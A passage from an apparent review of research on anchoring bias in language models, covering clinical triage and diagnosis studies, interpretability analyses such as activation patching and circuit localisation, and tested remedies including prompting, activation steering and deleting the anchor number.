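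Even a clear change in confidence would be weak evidence of anchoring. A model anchored on its first answer should stay close to it, so moving away from it would suggest the opposite. A more direct test would be to insert a random estimate into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, ask the question again, and compare the result with a version that attributes the same estimate to the user. The pricing experiment suggests that the user's figure would often have the stronger effect, at least with Claude Haiku 4.5, which readily abandoned its own price.

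### First impressions in diagnosis

In medicine, "anchoring" usually means sticking to a first impression after contrary evidence arrives, and often no number is involved. The first impression may still be good evidence. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, doctors can also benefit from a deliberate anchor, such as a figure for how common a disease is.

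*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on triage, the decision about how urgently an emergency patient needs care. The models read growing portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient and chose one of five urgency levels. The conversations opened with the chief complaint, the patient's reason for coming.

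The complaint is relevant, but the models made little use of anything after it. Deleting later parts of the conversation hardly changed how well their choices matched the correct levels. In the four open models, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on. When three clinicians and the models could choose when to decide, the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians' agreement with the correct levels was at least 0.887, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the best model scored 0.295.

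These results show more clearly that the models fail to use evidence than that they stick to whatever comes first. When Srirag and colleagues moved the complaint to the end, the models' final performance stayed about the same. The content of the complaint apparently mattered more than its position, although shuffling the whole conversation affected the results.

Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, isolated the effect of order better. GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who had two equally serious conditions. Each patient had two consultations, each opening with symptoms of a different condition. GPT-5.6 identified the condition that came up first about twice as often as the other, though the order should have made no difference because both were present. However, the opening may have affected the results by changing which questions GPT-5.6 asked. A model that keeps asking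 about the first condition learns less about the second, so it could miss the second even if it weighed every answer properly.

Other work uses the term "anchoring" more loosely. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, give examples that evaluators classed as anchoring, such as a model that kept diagnosing an infection through three rounds and missed a relapsed blood disorder. A model that didn't recognise the disorder would make the same error without anchoring. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), twelve clinical models became less accurate when patients described the same facts in a different voice. The models should have ignored the voice, but a change in style is closer to framing than to anchoring.

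Deference is easier to recognise when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated such patients with 1,273 exam questions in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. Accuracy fell from 82 to 74 per cent for GPT-4o and from 64 to 25 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All six models in the study are now old. The patients also played down facts that contradicted their belief, so their misleading accounts, as well as the models' deference, may have lowered accuracy.

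The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence than the share of errors that matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues point out that this share was above a third in every model. But each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match the belief a third of the time. The researchers had also picked the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief, so the models would probably have chosen it more often than the other wrong options anyway.

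Researchers have studied availability much less in practical tasks. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) classified GPT-5.2's mistakes on 193 questions from a British medical exam. The model answered each question three times in a fast mode and three times in a reasoning mode. Reviewers attributed 7 of the 30 fast-mode errors and 4 of the 16 reasoning-mode errors to availability. They attributed none of the fast-mode errors and one of the reasoning-mode errors to anchoring.

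Diyasena and colleagues' example of availability is a model that diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump, when a harmless growth is far more likely. They define availability as favouring a diagnosis that is probably over-represented in the training data, but they did not check the data. The reviewers inferred the cause of each error from the model's written explanation. The eleven availability errors came from at most five different questions.

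## What happens inside a model that anchors, and what weakens the effect?

Researchers can partly trace how an irrelevant number influences a model's answer, but the mechanism differs between models, and tracing it has not yet led to a reliable fix. Telling a model to think harder or to ignore the number has had mixed results. Deleting the number before the model reads it works, but can also remove useful evidence.

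### Activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. The smaller models described here have about 30. Every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Attention components move information between tokens, so a number near the start of the prompt can affect the state of a question's last word. Feed-forward components process each token's state separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer.

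Activation patching tests which internal states matter by replacing them one at a time. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which applies the method to positive and negative language, describes the usual procedure. For anchoring, it could go like this:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as the question about Gandhi's age after a slot machine that stopped on "XX", and save its internal states.
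2. Run it on an altered prompt in which the machine stopped on 79.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one state, such as that of a single token in layer 10, with the saved state from the clean run.
4. Check whether the answer returns to what it was in the clean run.

Suppose the answer "79" has a probability of 0.10 in the clean run and 0.30 in the altered one. If the patch lowers the probability to 0.12, the patch has undone 90 per cent of the anchor's effect. If the probability stays at 0.30, replacing that state alone makes no difference. Repeating the test for every token and layer shows where the number affects the answer.

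### Ten questions in one Llama model

Huang and colleagues used a version of this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose six comparison questions and four unrelated-number questions from SynAnchors, all of which had counted as anchored. Their clean prompt included the anchor. For the altered run, they added random noise to the model's initial representation of key words, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored one state at a time and calculated

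$$\Delta D_{KL} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{noisy}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{restored}})$$

Each *P* is the model's probability distribution over the first token of its estimate, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the noise creates a divergence of 2.0 and restoring a state reduces it to 0.5, that state's score is 1.5.

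The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than the question's subject. The model's own one-word reply to the comparison hardly mattered, which somewhat eases the concern that a model might anchor in the comparison format just to stay consistent with that reply. In the unrelated-number questions, the number mattered less than the question's subject and rarely had much influence in later layers.

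Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mostly while the model is combining tokens into meaningful units. The evidence for this is thin. They used only ten questions, and their score measures how much a state helps to reproduce the original answer, not whether it pulls the estimate towards the anchor. For example, scrambling the word "higher" in a question could change the answer even in a model that never anchors.

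The early-layer result may also indicate only where information leaves the anchor's position. The prediction depends only on the last token's state after the final layer, so the anchor's own state must stop mattering at some point. The anchor could still change the estimate in much later layers, through states at other positions.

### From layers to connections

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looks for the connections between model components that carry the anchoring effect. It uses 100 questions from human anchoring studies, each with nine possible answers labelled by letter. Each prompt describes a slot machine that stops on a low number, a high number or, in the control version, a string of Xs with the same token count. This design isolates the effect of the number better than random noise does, because the rest of the prompt stays the same.

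The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the one that matched the anchor:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

A logit is the model's raw score for an answer, and *m* is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The table converts the average change in *m* into the factor by which those odds fell.

| Model | Fall in odds, low anchor | Fall in odds, high anchor | Where the connections start |
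|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | Early layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.2 times | 4.1 times | Early layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 times | 9.9 times | Middle to late layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40 times | 1,200 times | Middle to late layers |

These factors look more dramatic than the shifts in the models' estimates. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the expected value moved by 14 per cent of the answer range after low anchors and 20 per cent after high ones.

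There are too many connections to patch each one separately, so the researchers estimated the effect of each patch:

$$\text{score} \approx (a_{\text{anchor}} - a_{\text{control}}) \cdot \frac{\partial(-m)}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the signal a connection carries. The first factor is how much the anchor changes that signal, and the second is how sensitive the model's preference is to the change. The best version of the method averages this sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

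They then checked the ranking by running the control prompt with only the top connections left intact, while all the others carried their signals from the anchored prompt. The share of the anchor's effect that this undoes is

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{anchor}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchor}}}$$

If *m* is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.6 with the top connections kept, *f* is 0.8. Keeping the top 5 per cent of connections gave an *f* of at least 0.68 in seven of the eight combinations of model and anchor direction, and 0.41 in the eighth. Keeping a random 5 per cent gave about zero. This is good evidence that the ranking found connections that matter.

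The study tested the same instruction-tuned Llama model as Huang and colleagues and also found that its early layers matter most for anchoring. In Qwen, however, the important connections started later, so the finding about early layers does not apply to all language models.

Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and connections found with one kind of anchor usually worked for the other. Instruction tuning made more difference than the kind of anchor. In the base Qwen model, the top 5 per cent of connections found in that model undid 92 per cent of the low anchors' effect, but the top 5 per cent found in the instruction-tuned version undid only 29 per cent. A repair designed for a base model might therefore fail after post-training.

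Individual figures at this size are unreliable, though. For low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the connections chosen using high anchors undid 81 per cent of the effect, while those chosen using low anchors undid 41 per cent, which would not happen if the connections were ranked exactly.

The shared route could also be a general mechanism for copying numbers from the prompt. The measure *m* can't rule this out, because it falls whenever the model scores the anchor's own answer higher, even if its scores for the other answers stay the same. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66 per cent of questions with nine options, but on only 2 per cent with two options. The connections found here may not be the ones that matter when a model writes its own estimate.

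### Attributing the shift to parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo asked how much the anchor contributes compared with the rest of the prompt, without looking inside the model. The method divides each prompt into four fields: the scene (such as a roulette wheel), the anchor number, the "higher or lower" question and the request for an estimate. It then calculates the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% with each of the 16 possible combinations of fields. The anchor's contribution to answer *i*, called its Banzhaf value, is

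$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \left[ v_i(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v_i(S) \right]$$

where *S* is one of the eight combinations without the anchor and $v_i$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability. Valencia-Clavijo averaged these values over all 101 answers and compared the average for the high anchor with that for the low one.

The attribution results did not always match the models' behaviour. GPT-Neo's estimates usually moved towards the anchor, but the high anchor often had a lower average contribution than the low one. Falcon's estimates also moved towards the anchor, but its attribution results went in both directions.

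The averaging can explain this mismatch. Suppose a model gives 20, 40 and 60 equal probabilities after the low anchor. Switching to the high anchor makes the model more likely to write something else, and multiplies those probabilities by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, whichever other fields are present. All three numbers become less probable, so the anchor's average contribution falls. But when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, which raises the expected value from 40 to 44. The attribution score therefore falls even though the model has moved towards the high anchor.

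Half of the eight combinations of fields also leave out the request for an estimate, so they measure the number's effect in a prompt that no user would send. Valencia-Clavijo's combined score for each model includes both behaviour and attribution. GPT-Neo's total was negative even though its estimates usually followed the anchor, so the total is a poor measure of how strongly a model anchors. A better attribution score would directly measure the anchor's contribution to the expected value.

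### Asking for more thought

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two models. The table shows the share of SynAnchors questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Request to rethink the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
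| Fine-tuning on unbiased answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting early and final layers | 37.5–38.5% | 38.0–40.0% |
| Two-stage reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The two-stage prompt first has the model set its own criteria, using the question "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" The model reasons for up to 128 tokens and then gives its final answer. The totals suggest that this helped Llama but not Qwen. The pattern is more consistent when the two question formats are separated. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

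| Model and format | Anchored before | Anchored after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparison | 23 of 60 | 11 of 58 |
| Qwen, comparison | 26 of 60 | 20 of 58 |
| Llama, unrelated number | 11 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Qwen, unrelated number | 14 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

In both models the prompt helped only when the question presented the anchor as a possible answer, not when the number was unrelated, possibly because "reference value" describes the anchor in a comparison question but not the number of notifications on a phone. The extra turn alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a plain request to rethink the answer made Qwen worse in both formats.

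Background knowledge raised the share of questions counted as anchored most in Llama with unrelated numbers, from 29 to 62 per cent. For example, a question about how much plastic packaging British homes throw away came with the fact that there are about 27.8 million households. Such facts add another number to the prompt, and the model may use it in a calculation that comes out differently each time. Since erratic answers also raise the relative error, part of the increase may not be anchoring.

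The fine-tuning results are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues kept the original results for the questions used in training, so the totals understate any change on new questions. Contrasting layers reduces the influence of the model's early predictions, which should help if anchoring is shallow, but it made little overall difference, even in Llama.

More reasoning of the ordinary kind does not seem to help either. Kraishan varied the reasoning budget and counted the tokens the models used. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 tokens at all three positive budgets, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the setting properly, going from zero to an average of 620 tokens, and its overall bias did not fall. The null result is therefore fairly informative about Claude but is weak evidence on whether much longer reasoning would help the others.

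Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, from a typical score of about 0.16. With so few questions, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### Telling a model to ignore the number

Lou and Sun tested a direct instruction in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. Their questions came from a prediction game. Each prompt included a fact that could help, such as last Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, and a second hint that gave another person's prediction, either low or high. They tried four remedies on the 12 questions with such hints, asking each model 30 times per condition.

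The table shows how far apart the model's average answers were after the two predictions, as a share of the difference between the predictions. The averages come from the published results for each question.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
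| Reflect on the answer | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the remedies clearly helped. Using someone else's prediction can be reasonable, so the first row doesn't prove an error, but a model told to ignore the prediction should not follow it almost completely. The wording may have made the prediction harder to ignore, because the instruction described it as coming from an expert.

Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better, but only in some cases. On eight questions, one prediction was above GPT-4's original answer and the other was below it, and the new answer was close to the original. For the temperature in Ottawa, GPT-4 answered 68°F without a prediction and 68.5°F when it saw both 60°F and 76°F. On the other four questions, both predictions were on the same side of the original answer. One answer rose from 16 to 22 and another from 6 to 10.

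Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from several angles. This is sensible if the sources are informative, but the results look like opposing anchors cancelling out, and users can't rely on that if they don't know the unanchored answer. Lou and Sun also compared the answers with the model's original ones, so the results don't show whether seeing both predictions made the forecasts more accurate.

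*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* shows that a warning can remove one effect of an earlier score but leave another. GPT-4.1 graded a summary with and without a record of an earlier failing score. One prompt told it to disregard earlier scores and revision history, and another told it to analyse each criterion separately.

| Prompt | Drop in grade when the record is shown | Change in grade per extra point in the earlier score |
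|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 0.46 | −0.01 |

After the warning, the grade no longer depended on whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but the presence of a failing record still lowered the grade by almost half a point. The researchers reasonably conclude that the warning failed to make the grading independent, although it did remove anchoring in the narrow sense on this text.

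The warning also worked better on the messaging campaigns, where a false label had lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy. With the warning, the model's accuracy was 74.4 per cent whether or not it saw the false label. These results cover one model and two tasks, so it makes sense to test a warning on a new task before relying on it.

### Steering the model's internal states

Another approach changes the model's internal states while it answers. *CogBias* tests this method, known as activation steering, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and averaged the difference in the model's states to get a direction **v**. During a test, they subtracted a multiple of that direction:

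$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is an internal state in a chosen layer and *α* is the strength of the change.

Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 27.9 per cent on average for judgement biases, a group that includes anchoring. Adding a debiasing instruction to the prompt, a simpler remedy, had lowered accuracy on the same group by 4.4 per cent. Steering reduced Llama's performance in 25 other tests by less than one percentage point on average. However, the setting for judgement biases lowered Qwen's performance by 19 points, which is far too much for practical use.

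It is also doubtful that the method found a direction specific to bias. Random directions reduced bias too, and the learned ones had an advantage of only 1.6 per cent. Directions learned for one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any way. The researchers tried 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model, so the best result needs confirming on new questions.

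The link to anchoring is even weaker. *CogBias* does not report a separate steering result for anchoring, and its example prompts for judgement biases are about whether past cases predict future performance and don't mention irrelevant numbers. It would be better to derive an anchoring direction from prompts that differ only in their instructions on how to treat a number.

### Removing the number

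Deleting a number is different from telling a model to ignore it. If *q* is the question and *a* the anchor, a model that has been told to ignore the anchor still calculates

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q,\ a,\ \text{"ignore } a\text{"})$$

An instruction to ignore the anchor leaves the anchor in the input and adds text that may or may not counteract it. In a typical language model, each token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so an instruction that comes after the anchor can't change how the model first processed it, only how later tokens use the result. If the model never receives the anchor, it calculates P(answer | *q*), the probability of an answer given only the question, which is the same whether the anchor was 10 or 65.

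The anchor has to be deleted completely. A number from an earlier message usually stays in the text the model reads, so the safest course is to ask again in a new conversation. Other traces of the anchor can remain even after the number is gone. In the grading experiment, merely calling a text a revision lowered some of GPT-4.1's grades, and a summary written by someone who saw the number may already be biased towards it.

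Deleting an anchor is right when it is a random number, such as a slot machine's output, but can be a serious mistake when it is real evidence. The invented commodities in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* are an extreme case, because without the anchor the model would have had nothing to base an estimate on.

The Bayesian formula for combining an estimate with a source shows how much deletion costs. If the model's own typical error is *σ* and the source's is *τ*, the best combination of the two has a typical error of

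$$\frac{\sigma\tau}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Suppose a model estimating a river's length is typically wrong by 600 km and its source by 200 km. Combining the two properly reduces the typical error to about 190 km, so deleting the source would more than triple the error. If the model is typically wrong by 100 km and the source by 600 km, the best combination is typically wrong by 99 km, so deleting the source would add only about 1 km.

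A model may not use the source properly, however. If it moves a share *k* of the way to the source's figure, its expected squared error is

$$(1-k)^2\sigma^2 + k^2\tau^2$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the squared error without the source, only if *k* is between zero and twice the ideal weight $w = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. A model that moves further than that towards the source's number does better without it. Suppose the model's own error is 200 km and the source's is 600 km, so the ideal weight is 0.10. A model that moves halfway to the source's number will have a typical error of about 316 km, and deleting the number would reduce that to 200 km.

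An operator who wants an independent estimate but also wants to use the number as evidence could ask the model for an estimate without showing it the number, then combine the two figures outside the model. The operator would need a rough idea of how reliable each figure is, but could then deliberately choose how much weight to give the source. None of the remedy studies described here tested this approach.
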